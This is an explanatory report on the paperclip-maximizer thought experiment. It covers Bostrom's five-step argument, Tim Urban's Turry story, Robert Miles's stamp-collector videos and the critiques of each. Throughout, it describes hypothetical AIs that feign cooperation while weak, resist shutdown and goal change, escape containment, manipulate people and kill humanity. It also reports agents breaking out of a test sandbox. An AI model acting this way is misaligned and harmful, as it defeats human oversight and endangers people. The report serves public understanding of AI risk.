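# How a blog story, a video series and a game spread the paperclip parable

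## The paperclip thought experiment before 2015

A paperclip maximizer is an imagined artificial intelligence (AI) whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which ends up turning everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. The idea comes from philosophy, but many people first met it, or a close variant, in Tim Urban's story about a handwriting robot called Turry on the blog Wait But Why (2015), Robert Miles's videos about a stamp-collecting machine (from 2015), or Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017). All three retell an argument that was more than a decade old when the first of them appeared. This report covers what each work taught about the danger and whom it brought into AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm.

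### Bostrom's two statements

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, put the parable into an academic paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper is about what might follow if people built a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. He uses paperclips twice, first to warn readers against expecting humanlike motives from a machine. A superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and would resist any attempt to change it. Some pages later, he imagines a well-meaning team of programmers making "a big mistake" in designing the goal system, so that the machine converts the earth, then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

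Neither passage mentions anyone dying, though Bostrom says elsewhere in the paper that a superintelligence could kill off all other agents. The paper is also more optimistic than its reputation suggests. Bostrom concludes that the safest course is probably to build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could protect people from other dangers, such as the use of nanotechnology in war. He also suggests asking the machine to work out what its makers really meant.

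His book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) is darker, and discusses paperclips in a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?" They are an example of what he calls infrastructure profusion, in which a machine builds an enormous apparatus to serve a harmless-looking goal. He gave a shorter version in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), an interview with his publisher, Oxford University Press. He said that a powerful enough paperclip maximizer might have reason to eliminate people so that nobody could switch it off, and might also have a use for the atoms in their bodies to make more clips. He added that most possible final goals seem to have similar implications, though they aren't evil in themselves.

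Bostrom may not have been the first to use the example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, mentioned a hostile AI making an infinite number of paperclips on the Extropians mailing list in March 2003, about five months before Bostrom's paper went online. Academics write conference papers well ahead of the conference, so the dates do not settle who had the idea first. LessWrong, the community website on reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky founded, credited Bostrom in an early wiki entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, and Yudkowsky in its successor, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. On another mailing list, SL4, Yudkowsky used "making lots of paperclips" in passing as the opposite of creating a friendly AI. According to LessWrong, the choice of paperclips was deliberate, because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips stir no feelings, whereas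 curing cancer or winning a war would.

### The argument in five steps

The parable packs together several claims that people can accept or reject separately. In order, they are:

1. Intelligence does not fix goals.
2. Nearly any goal makes resources and survival useful.
3. The machine becomes far more capable than people.
4. It hides its aims until it is strong.
5. People die as a side effect, without malice.

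Step 1 is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) stated in *The Superintelligent Will* as the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a step towards a final one. For the paperclip maximizer, making paperclips is the final goal and getting steel wire is an instrumental one. If the thesis holds, a brilliant machine could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island. This is one of the examples from Bostrom's book that Quillette (2024) recalled ten years later.

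This step works only if "intelligence" means skill at finding means to an end. Some philosophers object that the rest of the argument depends on the machine having general intelligence, which ought to include the ability to ask whether an end is worth having. A reader who commented under Bostrom's 2014 interview similarly objected that no superhuman intelligence would adopt a goal so stupid. The usual reply is that a machine could understand ethics without being moved by it. Yudkowsky's own list of the argument's premises includes the claim that moral internalism, the view that whoever grasps a moral truth is thereby motivated to act on it, is false. The economist Bryan Caplan, who answered the list point by point in Caplan (2016), granted that AIs are not "automatically nice" and found the rest too full of jargon to judge. Even if all of this is granted, it shows only that a genius with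 a passion for paperclips could exist, not that anyone would build one.

Step 2 is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine working on the Riemann hypothesis (a mathematical conjecture that was unproved when Bostrom wrote) would both seek more computers and try to stop people from switching them off. The same reasoning explains why the paperclip machine Bostrom described in 2003 resists having its goal changed, since it would make fewer paperclips if it had a different goal.

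The psychologist Steven Pinker thought this was projection. *Superintelligence 12*, from a 2014 LessWrong reading group on the book, sets Bostrom's chapter beside a passage in which Pinker complains of "a parochial alpha-male psychology" and points out that being smart is different from wanting something. That last point is very nearly step 1, so Pinker and Bostrom agree on more than it seems. They disagree about whether a machine with no urge to dominate would still seek control because control is useful for whatever it does want. Step 2 doesn't require such an urge, but it does require a machine that plans far ahead and a goal that always leaves more to do.

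Asking for a fixed number of paperclips may not solve the problem. Bostrom considers a machine told to make a million, in a passage that the philosopher John Danaher quotes and discusses in a commentary for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute. Bostrom argues that a rational machine would never be quite certain it had made its million, since its cameras and counters might be wrong. Let *p* be the probability that it has fallen short. If more work lowers *p* even slightly, and nothing in the goal counts against that work, then working is better than stopping whenever *p* is above zero, which it always is. So the machine keeps making clips, and perhaps builds a giant computer to think through the ways it could have miscounted. Telling it to settle for 95 per cent confidence may not help either, because nothing guarantees that it would reach 95 per cent in a way people would have chosen.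 Danaher admitted that he did not know what to make of all this.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that gathering more resources has no drawback for the machine. The organisers of the reading group noted that short time horizons, or goals that take few resources to fulfil, should make it less worthwhile to grab more. One member proposed ordering the machine to make ten paperclips and otherwise leave the world as it was, arguing that a machine able to understand the first half of the order could understand the second. That seems right, but it is still difficult to write "as it was" into a goal that the machine pursues as its own.

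So far the machine has a motive and no power. Step 3 supplies the power, usually through a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence in days or months, too quick for people to react. A system that matched an average engineer in March and outdid every research institute on earth by May would be an example. Bostrom wrote in 2003 of "days rather than years". His book's scale is stricter than the common usage: the reading group's notes in *Superintelligence 6* give minutes to days for a fast takeoff and put months or years under "moderate". The notes also set out his model of the process:

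rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom worries about the case in which the system improves itself. If optimization power grows in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion, the two cancel out and growth is linear. A fast takeoff therefore depends on further improvements staying easy after the system has made the easiest ones, and algebra can't establish whether they will.

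Speed may not be essential. LessWrong describes a paperclip catastrophe without an intelligence explosion, in which society has already handed most of its work to machines and a moderately capable AI takes over the rest using some narrow trick. But step 3 does require a decisive lead over everyone who might stop the machine, including other AIs.

People would presumably test such a machine before they trusted it. Step 4 answers this objection with what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, when an AI that behaved well because it was weak stops doing so because it has become strong. A paperclip maximizer might run a stationery factory obediently for years, then turn on its owners once they could no longer stop it. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, shows how sensible people could let this happen. In its scenario, smarter robots have meant fewer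 accidents for decades, and everyone has concluded that smarter is safer. Researchers test a new general AI in a closed environment, find it cooperative, and release it. In the takeover scenario that the reading group summarised in *Superintelligence 8*, the AI has by then become the main force behind its own improvement, and it pretends to be nice while it prepares a plan.

A turn can also happen without years of pretence. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do that only by being helpful and pleasant and by earning money. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. Until then, it has nothing to hide. The version with a long deception requires much more of the machine, which must know that people are judging it, care about what happens long after the test, and keep up the act under whatever inspection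 its makers can manage. If such a machine would behave as well in the laboratory as a safe one, nobody could use good behaviour there to tell which of the two they had. Danaher thought the idea had significant epistemic drawbacks, and they are hard to dismiss, since the most natural kind of reassurance cannot settle the worry.

In step 5, people die. A paperclip maximizer "doesn't hate you but you're made out of atoms", as Yudkowsky put it in the list that Caplan answered, and leaving you alive would mean fewer clips. Of the two motives in Bostrom's interview, killing people so that they cannot reach the off switch is deliberate, if not malicious, and only killing them by using their atoms is strictly a side effect. Either way, the step works only if people are made of, or depend on, things the machine can use, and if the machine's goal gives their survival no weight. In a passage that Danaher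 quotes, Yudkowsky denied that a nearly right goal would be enough to save them, comparing it to a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does not connect you to someone 90 per cent similar.

The parable ends as it does only if all five steps hold. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the ending has about a one in three chance. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book from a German university, describes existential catastrophe as "a plausible default outcome" of a superintelligence explosion, though people tend to tell the story as if the catastrophe were certain.

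### How a machine might come to want paperclips

The steps leave out where the goal came from, and there are two quite different answers.

A misspecified goal is one that a machine pursues as its designers wrote it, but that isn't what they wanted. A factory owner orders "as many paperclips as possible", meaning as many as customers will buy, and the machine carries out the order as written. Bostrom's programmers with their big mistake are another example. In his book, people also ask an AI to make them smile, and it paralyses their faces into smiles. When they forbid it to touch their facial muscles, it electrically stimulates their brains instead. A clever enough machine would know what they had meant, but its goal would still be to produce smiles. It would have no reason to care about their intention, except to play along with it while the machine was weak.

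Inner misalignment occurs when a trained system ends up pursuing a goal other than the one it was trained on. Suppose the factory owner never asks for maximum output, and the company instead trains a system to keep customers satisfied. Over millions of practice orders, a satisfied customer and a full box of paperclips nearly always go together, so the system may learn to pursue full boxes instead. It would do well on any test that resembled its training, but once it could fill boxes without customers, it would do so whether or not they were satisfied. An owner who had misspecified the goal could, at least in principle, have written a better one, but that would not help here, because the written goal was fine and the fault lies in what the training produced. Bostrom's 2003 text plainly describes a misspecified goal, although Yudkowsky has since said that inner misalignment was the lesson he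 intended, according to LessWrong.

### Who could have met the argument

Until 2014, people more or less had to look for the paperclip maximizer to find it. Bostrom's paper appeared in a conference volume on systems research and cybernetics and on his own website. LessWrong had a wiki entry and years of posts, mostly by and for people who already knew the vocabulary. Bostrom's book came out in 2014. *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), called the book a "dense meditation" and also a *Times* best-seller. LessWrong announced its reading group for the book at the end of August 2014. The group read a section a week and was still in chapter 8 in early December.

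The press spread the idea further that autumn. A post of 16 September on the discussion site MetaFilter, *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), pointed readers to an excerpt from the book in *Slate*, a review in *Reason* and a new article in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*. The *Chronicle* article, which also appeared on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge as *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, gives the whole parable in one paragraph. The machine collects paperclips, makes itself smarter to collect more, buys them, steals them and perhaps turns the earth into a factory. The paragraph takes half a minute to read and gives very few reasons why the story would end this way.

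Between the paragraph and the 300-page book, there was little for a curious person with no background in philosophy to read. Bostrom doubted that fiction could fill the gap. In his interview with Oxford University Press, he described a "good-story bias". He said films and novels need humanlike heroes and a long struggle, but he thought it far more likely that nothing unusual would happen until everybody was suddenly dead. Four months later, Tim Urban tried fiction, with a story about a robot that practises its handwriting.

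## Turry, the handwriting robot: Wait But Why, January 2015

Tim Urban writes and illustrates Wait But Why, a blog of very long explanatory posts with stick-figure drawings, which he and Andrew Finn founded in 2013. He published *The AI Revolution* (2015) in two parts, the first on 22 January and the second, which contains the Turry story, later that month. An admirer who announced an abridged version on Product Hunt, a website for new products, put the two parts at 23,532 words, or about an hour and a half of reading. Futurist Gerd's *Must-read piece by Tim Urban (WaitButWhy)* (2015) quotes Urban's opening note, which says the post took three weeks because he "could not believe" what he was reading.

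He had mostly been reading three books. In his source list, he recommends Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the most rigorous, James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* as the best overview, and *The Singularity Is Near*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, as controversial and a lot of fun. He also gives a longer list of articles, including work by several sceptics, but the post draws most of its fear from Bostrom and most of its hope from Kurzweil.

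The first part, which Gizmodo Australia republished, relies heavily on Kurzweil. Urban imagines bringing a man from 1750 to 2015, where the shock might kill him, and says that a man brought from 1500 to 1750 would survive. Kurzweil's explanation is that being more advanced lets a society progress faster, and he expects the 21st century to achieve 1,000 times the progress of the 20th. Urban then sorts AI into narrow AI, which does one thing such as playing chess, general AI, which matches people in every area, and superintelligence. He describes an intelligence explosion that leads from general AI to superintelligence. A program at the level of a "village idiot" improves itself until it reaches Einstein's level, which makes the next improvement easier. The blogger Jason Kottke (2015) highlighted this passage in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*.

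In the second part, on Wait But Why (2015), Urban asks when superintelligence will arrive and whether people will survive it. He relies on a survey of several hundred AI experts by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, in which the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. Respondents put the chance of superintelligence at 10 per cent within two years of human-level AI and 75 per cent within thirty. Urban guesses that they would have given even odds at twenty years, which would mean superintelligence by 2060. On average, they gave human-level AI a 52 per cent chance of a good outcome and a 31 per cent chance of a bad one.

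Urban places the optimists, led by Kurzweil, on "Confident Corner" and the worriers, including Bostrom, on "Anxious Avenue". He first describes the optimists' view at length and with enthusiasm, including cures for ageing and giant cubes of apple. When he turns to the worriers, he admits that films about evil robots had always struck him as unrealistic, and that he couldn't see why anyone would build a dangerous machine. He then tells a story to answer these doubts.

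### The story, told twice

Robotica is a start-up with 15 employees, and its most promising product is Turry, a simple AI system that writes notes by hand with a mechanical arm. Companies will want these notes because people are more likely to open mail that seems to come from a person. Turry practises writing one note, "We love our customers. ~Robotica", over and over. It photographs each attempt and compares it with thousands of handwriting samples. The attempt is rated GOOD if it matches closely enough and BAD if it doesn't, and Turry learns from the ratings. Its programmed goal is to write and test as many notes as it can, as fast as it can, while finding ways to become more accurate and efficient. Turry keeps this goal to the end of the story, however clever it becomes, which illustrates the orthogonality thesis, step 1 of the argument.

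Turry gets better at handwriting, and then at improving itself, which begins step 3. It devises a way to scan its photographs three times faster. The engineers load some books and articles into it and enjoy talking to it. One day they ask what would help it, as they often do, and instead of more memory or more samples Turry asks for a large library of casual English, so that it can learn slang. The easy way to provide that is to connect it to the internet. Robotica, like all AI companies in the story, forbids this for any self-learning AI. But competitors are close behind, Turry seems far less intelligent than a person, and the engineers can always disconnect it, so they connect it for an hour. This is an ordinary human decision outside the five steps, an exception made under commercial pressure to a rule that has never yet seemed to matter.

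A month later, the engineers start coughing. Within five minutes everyone in the office is dead, and by the end of the day so is everyone else on earth (step 5). Turry keeps working, using nanoassemblers, tiny machines that build things out of atoms, to dismantle large parts of the planet and turn them into solar panels, paper, pens and copies of itself. Neat stacks of notes a mile high cover what is left. Turry then builds probes to continue on asteroids and other planets. The stacks and the probes illustrate step 2, since a machine built to make as many notes as possible has a use for every atom it can reach.

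The story has no hero and no fight, which is the shape Bostrom had thought unsuited to fiction. Urban makes it work by retelling it from the machine's side. In the retelling, Turry was already superintelligent when it asked for slang. It had been playing dumb, and it chose the request because it could predict how the engineers would discuss it (step 4). During its hour online, it copied its code to other servers and tricked hundreds of people into doing small jobs, such as delivering DNA to laboratories, which together produced self-replicating nanobots. The nanobots spread over the earth for a month and then all released poison gas at once. Urban borrows Bostrom's names for the stages: covert preparation, escape, strike and overt operation.

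The Turry story explains the treacherous turn better than any earlier popular version, because on the first telling the reader knows only what the engineers know. Most readers would probably have connected Turry to the internet too.

### Turry isn't evil

Urban's own lesson is that people misread such a story by anthropomorphizing, or attributing human motives to something that isn't human. Turry doesn't hate people any more than you hate your hair when you cut it. Urban writes that nobody seriously worried about AI expects it to turn evil as it does in films.

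Urban compares a guinea pig with a tarantula. If a friend promised that neither would bite, he would happily hold the guinea pig but would drop the tarantula, because its mind is so unlike his. He argues that if the tarantula became far more intelligent than any human, it would still be a spider, without empathy or a sense of humour. A superintelligence would be even stranger, since it wouldn't be an animal at all. On this view, evil machines in films are falsely comforting, because a machine that hates us is at least a little like us.

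The comparison makes step 1 vivid, but it assumes that the designers have left the machine's inner workings alien, which they might not do. Urban allows for this when he says that a machine would lack empathy unless someone had programmed it in, though he thinks that would be very hard to do reliably. He gives examples of kind-sounding goals that end badly. A machine told to end hunger kills everyone, and so does one told to preserve as much life as possible, because people kill more living things than any other species does. The best proposal he found was Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which would have the machine do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes agreed. Urban was not excited about the future depending on that sentence.

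Turry has both of the motives for killing that Bostrom gave in his interview. It gasses people mainly because they might switch it off or alter its goal, which Urban compares to taking antibiotics. He adds that their atoms are useful to it, as lettuce is to someone making salad. The clearest example of death as a side effect is a different machine, mentioned in an aside, that turns the earth into hard drives because its job is to store as many digits of pi as possible. It needn't have thought about people at all. Urban's style also works against his warning. He calls Turry "she" throughout and writes that "she played nice", so a reader could easily remember the robot as treacherous and forget that it was indifferent to people.

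### What Luke Muehlhauser corrected

The most detailed reply from inside the field came on 20 May, when Luke Muehlhauser (2015) went through both parts passage by passage in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*. Muehlhauser worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group that Yudkowsky had co-founded, and shared Urban's worry. He welcomed the post and said he agreed with it in general. He was warmest about the passage on evil robots, thanking Urban for it and saying he was tired of clearing up that confusion, even among AI scientists.

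Many of Muehlhauser's corrections concern the optimistic material. Urban had written that scientists could already emulate a flatworm's brain, and Muehlhauser replied, "No we haven't." He doubted that any neuroscientist expected to reverse-engineer the human brain by 2030, or that any nanotechnologist expected advanced nanotechnology in the 2020s. The figure of 86 per cent for the accuracy of Kurzweil's predictions was Kurzweil's own assessment, and independent graders had given him a much lower score. Muehlhauser also preferred the survey's results for the most-cited AI scientists alone, whose median date for human-level AI was 2050. He thought Urban had made the people on Anxious Avenue too optimistic, since many were 65 to 85 per cent confident that superintelligence would lead to extinction.

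Muehlhauser objected to Urban's statement that Turry began as "Friendly AI" and turned "Unfriendly". In the usual sense of those terms, a machine that becomes dangerous when it gets stronger was unfriendly all along and only lacked the power to do harm. Muehlhauser acknowledged that Urban says much the same later in the post, but the two statements are inconsistent. He also rejected the claim that AI systems have whatever goals their makers program into them. Most systems of the time had no overall goal. He supposed that Siri followed a long list of rules for responding to commands and wasn't trying to be useful. A system needs goals when it has to act in too many different situations to list, as when an operator gives a Predator drone a destination and leaves it to find the route.

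Muehlhauser ended with his most important point. Urban had imagined developers who give an early system a crude goal and plan to revise it for safety later. Muehlhauser thought revising the goal probably wouldn't be enough, because most designs for general AI couldn't be made robustly safe with any goal. He compared this to asking a security expert to make Microsoft Windows unhackable in three years. The expert would have to start from a different system, one that others had spent decades designing for security. In October 2017 Muehlhauser modified this passage and added a note calling the view contentious. He remained pessimistic, but gave substantial weight to the views of people who were more hopeful.

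Urban was torn between caution and the hope that superintelligence might arrive in time to save him from dying, and he ended by asking his readers to think and talk about the subject more. Muehlhauser ended by telling gifted mathematicians and computer scientists that MIRI was hiring. A commenter called Rob Miles, apparently the maker of the stamp-collector videos, praised Urban's post and hoped that a revised version would include the corrections, but Turry still turns from Friendly to Unfriendly in the post.

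### Could a handwriting program do this?

The largest gap in the story is between Turry's handwriting and her other abilities. Copying letters more accurately doesn't require any knowledge of banks or DNA laboratories, and a program that learns from GOOD and BAD ratings of its handwriting gets no reward for learning about them. Urban fills the gap with some books, a speech module and "something a bit new and innovative" in the self-improvement code, and his explanation depends heavily on that unspecified innovation. A machine already capable of general planning would find that learning about people might help it write more notes, but it would then no longer be a narrow handwriting program.

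Muehlhauser also doubted this. He expected human engineers to do most of the work of getting from existing systems to general AI, with self-improvement taking over only near the end or afterwards. He said that in 2015 almost nobody was working directly on the kind of self-improvement an intelligence explosion would need. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks later mocked the idea that after 62 years of trying, researchers were about to make all the necessary breakthroughs at once.

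Self-improvement looks much less remote now. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in 2026 Meta's chief AI officer warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. But he was talking about general models, not machines that do one job. A present-day Robotica would probably use a general model to write its notes, which would remove the least believable step in Urban's story without changing the rest of the plot.

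Urban says that Turry goes through a fast takeoff, although the survey he had just quoted gave only a 10 per cent chance of getting from human-level AI to superintelligence within two years. The plot depends on this speed because, before Turry becomes superintelligent and can hide whatever it likes, there must be a period when it is clever enough to alarm the engineers but too clumsy to conceal this from them. They may miss that period if it lasts an afternoon, but if it lasts three years, they will probably notice, and their competitors will have similar machines.

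After the escape, speed matters less and secrecy matters more, because Turry's preparations take a month. But they also work perfectly the first time, so Turry would have had to invent working nanobots almost without experiments. Muehlhauser pointed out that much knowledge comes only from interacting with the world, where even a one-second experiment is slow for a computer. After publication, Urban added a note of caution about nanobots. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had founded the field, wrote to him that "gray goo", the old idea of runaway nanobots eating the planet, "belongs with the zombies". Drexler was talking about an accident, while Turry's nanobots follow a plan, but the story still depends on a technology that nobody had. A superintelligence might well find another weapon, but anyone who gives that reply is assuming step 3 rather than supporting it.

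Urban blames the goal. Robotica asked for as many notes as possible, and Turry supplied them. The goal was misspecified, and the damage comes from the word "many". Urban blurs this point when he says elsewhere that Turry only wants to be good at writing that one note, because a machine whose only goal was quality would have much less use for a galaxy full of paper.

But the story also contains a training process, and Urban never explains how an English sentence became the goal of a machine that learns from ratings. Turry might have learned to pursue high ratings, and then it could hold one of the samples up to its camera and never write another note. That would be a different misspecified goal. Or it might have learned to care about something that merely accompanied good handwriting in practice, such as covering cards with neat loops. That would be inner misalignment, and rewording the goal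 would not have fixed it. Muehlhauser's comparison with Windows is closer to this possibility than anything in Urban's post, because it places the fault in the system rather than the instruction.

### The science-fiction objection

Sceptics still raise the objection that Urban tried to answer in advance. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay in Persuasion, treats the whole fear as a science-fiction trope in which machines rise up and "decide to wipe us all out". It also suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" to see how much more plausible the sentence becomes. An AI that could design a deadly virus could also design the vaccine, and might help to stop an asteroid or a famine.

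Urban's story already answers the first point. Turry decides to kill people only because they stand in the way of its note-writing, and nobody gave it a wish to rule. The test is also weaker than it looks, because the two sentences aren't symmetrical. A machine can harm people while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with them, but it will reliably save them only if its goal gives their survival some weight. Urban would have agreed about the vaccines, having spent thousands of words on the good that superintelligence could do. None of this answers the essay's other doubt, whether AI is anywhere near having such power.

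In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Yascha Mounk gave a more concrete reply to Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford and who called extinction by AI a "made-up risk". Mounk described a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents working on test problems in a closed environment had broken out of it to look for solutions on the internet. Kaplan remained unworried. The incident is a fairly good real-life example of step 2, since internet access was useful for the task and the agents obtained it. It is also oddly close to Turry's request for slang. But the agents were looking for test answers, and one can accept the example and still agree with Kaplan about extinction.

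### Readers, admirers and Urban's later remarks

Nobody seems to have published a reader count for the post alone. The first part had about 22,000 shares on social media by the day the second appeared. Y Combinator (2018), the start-up investor, introduced Urban on its podcast by saying people had read his posts on AI, Elon Musk and the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why we see no aliens) "millions of times", but that covers three subjects and several posts. 20VC's *Scaling Wait But Why to 600,000 Subs* (2023) gives over 600,000 subscribers and about half a million visitors a month for the whole blog. Four months after publication, Muehlhauser estimated that the two parts were probably among the most-read introductions to superintelligence since Kurzweil's book. These figures all concern reach. Only later surveys covered how many people first heard of AI risk from Urban or changed career because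 of him.

Kottke recommended the post to his readers in February 2015. In June, Melody Guan called it a "perfect primer for the layperson" in *Wait But Why* (2015), published on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication, named Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as fans of the blog, which isn't the same as recommending this post. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, later made an audio version of Urban's first part for its course readings.

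The post also had admirers among people who wanted to build AI. The investor Joe Lonsdale introduced Urban in *Ep 108* in 2025 by saying that his 2015 predictions had "shaped how many builders thought about the future". This influence didn't necessarily make anyone more careful, and half of the post is about how wonderful superintelligence could be.

In a later talk at Wharton, Urban argued, much as he had in the post, that AI was advancing rapidly without enough thought about the consequences. He talked about the road to general AI and its "dark paths" in This Week in Startups' *Tim Urban on the path to AGI and trends in tech history* (2023). He and Lonsdale discussed how he had predicted the AI revolution and whether AI research should pause.

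## The stamp collector: Robert Miles's videos, 2015 to 2018

Turry becomes dangerous through a long chain of events at one company. Five months after Urban published the story, Robert Miles explained the same danger with a machine whose whole design fits into a few lines. He did so in *Deadly Truth of General AI?*, an eight-minute video released on 17 June 2015 by Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing. According to the channel's summary, the video is about the danger of assuming that general AI will be the same as human intelligence.

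In Miles's example, a stamp collector builds a device to get more stamps, connects it to the internet and switches it on. Getting stamps remains the device's only purpose.

### The formula

The device has an accurate model of the world. For any data it could send over the internet, the model predicts what would happen as a result. The device goes through every possible sequence of data, counts the stamps that each would bring in by the end of a fixed period, such as a year, and sends the sequence with the highest count. In symbols:

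a′ = arg max S(M(a)), taken over every a in A

- A is the set of all sequences of data that the device could send during the year.
- a is any one of those sequences.
- M(a) is the state of the world that the model predicts for the end of the year if the device sends a.
- S(M(a)) is the number of stamps in the collection in that state of the world.
- "arg max" means "the a that makes this number largest", and a′ is that sequence, the one the device sends.

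Each sequence amounts to a plan, because the data could be a bid, an e-mail, a payment, a computer virus or an order to a factory. Dalcol (2021), who retold the video in a critical Twitter thread, starts with an eBay bid that wins 20 stamps and ends with a plan to wipe out humanity and recycle people's atoms. The table adds other plans between these two. Its numbers are illustrative, except for the 20 stamps. The third plan assumes a billion printers, each printing a hundred sheets of a hundred stamps.

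| Plan | Stamps after a year |
|---|---|
| Win one auction on eBay | 20 |
| Spend the collector's savings at stamp dealers | 5,000 |
| Infect the world's printers and print stamps until the paper runs out | 10 trillion |
| Seize factories and turn everything except people and their farms into stamps | 900,000 trillion |
| Do the same without sparing people or farms | 1,000,000 trillion |

The device chooses the last plan, which yields the most stamps because people and farms contain material that could be made into stamps. The formula doesn't mention people, and nobody wrote a rule in favour of killing them. The device would make the same choice even if sparing everyone meant making just one fewer stamp. It would choose a harmless plan just as readily if that plan yielded the most. And if nothing sent over the internet within a year could bring about the last two plans, the device would hijack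 the printers, which would be illegal and very disruptive but would leave people alive.

A real model would sometimes be wrong, and the formula can allow for that:

a′ = arg max Σ P(w | a) × S(w), taken over every a in A

Here w is a possible state of the world at the end of the year, P(w | a) is the probability of that state if the device sends a, and Σ adds up the results for all possible states. The device now maximises the average number of stamps it can expect. Suppose the last plan has one chance in a thousand of working and otherwise yields nothing. Its average is still 1,000 trillion stamps, a hundred times as many as the printers are certain to produce. Uncertainty therefore doesn't make the device cautious, but it could make it less violent. If sparing people doubled the chance of success, because fewer of them fought back, the fourth plan would beat the fifth.

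### What the device can do without

Urban relied on self-improvement to explain how a handwriting program learned to deal with DNA laboratories. Miles's device never improves itself, but has all its ability from the moment the collector switches it on, because its design includes an accurate model of the world. This removes the weakest step in Urban's plot, but only by assuming the ability Urban had tried to explain. The example can show what such a machine would do, but it gives no reason to think that anyone will have one.

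The device also has no personality, and it can deceive people without a hidden motive. In one sequence of data it could send, it releases a virus in January and the alarmed collector unplugs it. In another, it sends polite e-mails to dealers until March and releases the virus once it has copied itself elsewhere. The second sequence brings in more stamps, so the device sends it. To an onlooker this would look like a treacherous turn, step 4 of the argument, but the device has followed the same rule throughout. It protects itself for the same reason, because being unplugged early usually means fewer stamps.

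The device does not need to be conscious either. In *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles*, an interview for the Machine Ethics podcast (Byford and Miles, 2021), Miles described a machine that predicts the results of its possible actions, scores those results and takes the action with the best score. He saw no step in that process that would require consciousness. He added that people should avoid making conscious machines if they had the choice, partly because it might be wrong to switch a faulty one off.

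The collector misspecified the goal. He wanted a better collection, and he would have ruled out theft and murder if he had thought of them, but S only counts stamps. Inner misalignment, which Miles explained in later videos, can't occur here because the device isn't trained and S defines its goal. The lack of training makes the example easier to follow than the Turry story, but also less like modern AI, which gets most of its behaviour from training.

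### Where the device came from

Miles probably didn't invent the device. *Nick J. Hay, M.S*, the Lifeboat Foundation's short biography of a computer scientist at Berkeley, quotes his article *The Stamp Collecting Device*, which appears to date from 2007. In the article, a stamp collector and AI enthusiast builds a machine that will run for one year, sending and receiving packets, the small units in which data travel over the internet. The machine uses a model of the universe to work out the final state for every possible sequence of packets, then outputs the sequence that leads to the most stamps.

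The biography doesn't mention Miles, so his debt to Hay is an inference. But it is unlikely that two people separately thought of a stamp collector, an internet connection, a model of the world and a search through everything the machine could send. Their conclusions also match. Hay imagines readers asking whether the device would realise that this wasn't what the collector had in mind, or be satisfied with 170,000 stamps. He replies that the device doesn't ask itself questions, because its complete design is known and includes nothing that would do so. He adds that it "is not well understood by analogy to humans", which is almost the same as Computerphile's summary of the video.

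Hay's other work may explain why the design is so extravagant. He studied computer science at the University of Auckland, where he wrote theses on optimal agents and on universal prediction. He also wrote about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every pattern a computer program could produce. No real computer could carry it out in full, but theorists study such ideals to find out what perfect reasoning would lead to, regardless of how much computing it would take. The stamp device looks like an ideal of this kind that has been given the goal of collecting stamps.

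An essay with a similar title has caused some confusion about the source. *The Stamp Collector* (Soares, 2015) tells a story about a robot that always chooses whatever gets it the most stamps. Nate Soares worked at MIRI, and his essay came out in the same year as the video, but it isn't about danger. In the story, some naive philosophers discover that the robot's program gets information about the world only through its sensors. They conclude that the robot can't really want stamps, and must want a high number on the stamp counter in its head. The narrator tests this by offering the robot either one stamp, or no stamps and an extra ten on the counter. The robot takes the stamp, and still does so when the narrator offers to set the counter as high as it will go.

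Soares was arguing against the idea that people can care only about their own feelings. A mother who jumps in front of a car to save her child wants the child to live, and she needn't be seeking pleasure for herself. No documented link connects the essay to Miles's video, and Soares mentions neither Miles nor Hay.

The essay helps explain the formula. Soares describes his robot as a program that predicts how many stamps would follow from each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction. The robot is a smaller version of Miles's device, and it counts stamps in the predicted world. A machine that tried to maximize the number on its own counter could set the counter to its maximum and leave the world's printers alone, much as Turry might have held one good sample up to its camera. It might still guard the counter against anyone who wanted to reset it. One reader of the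 essay objected that nobody yet knew how to tie a machine's goals to the outside world in this way, and Miles's example also assumes a solution to that problem.

### Nobody could build it

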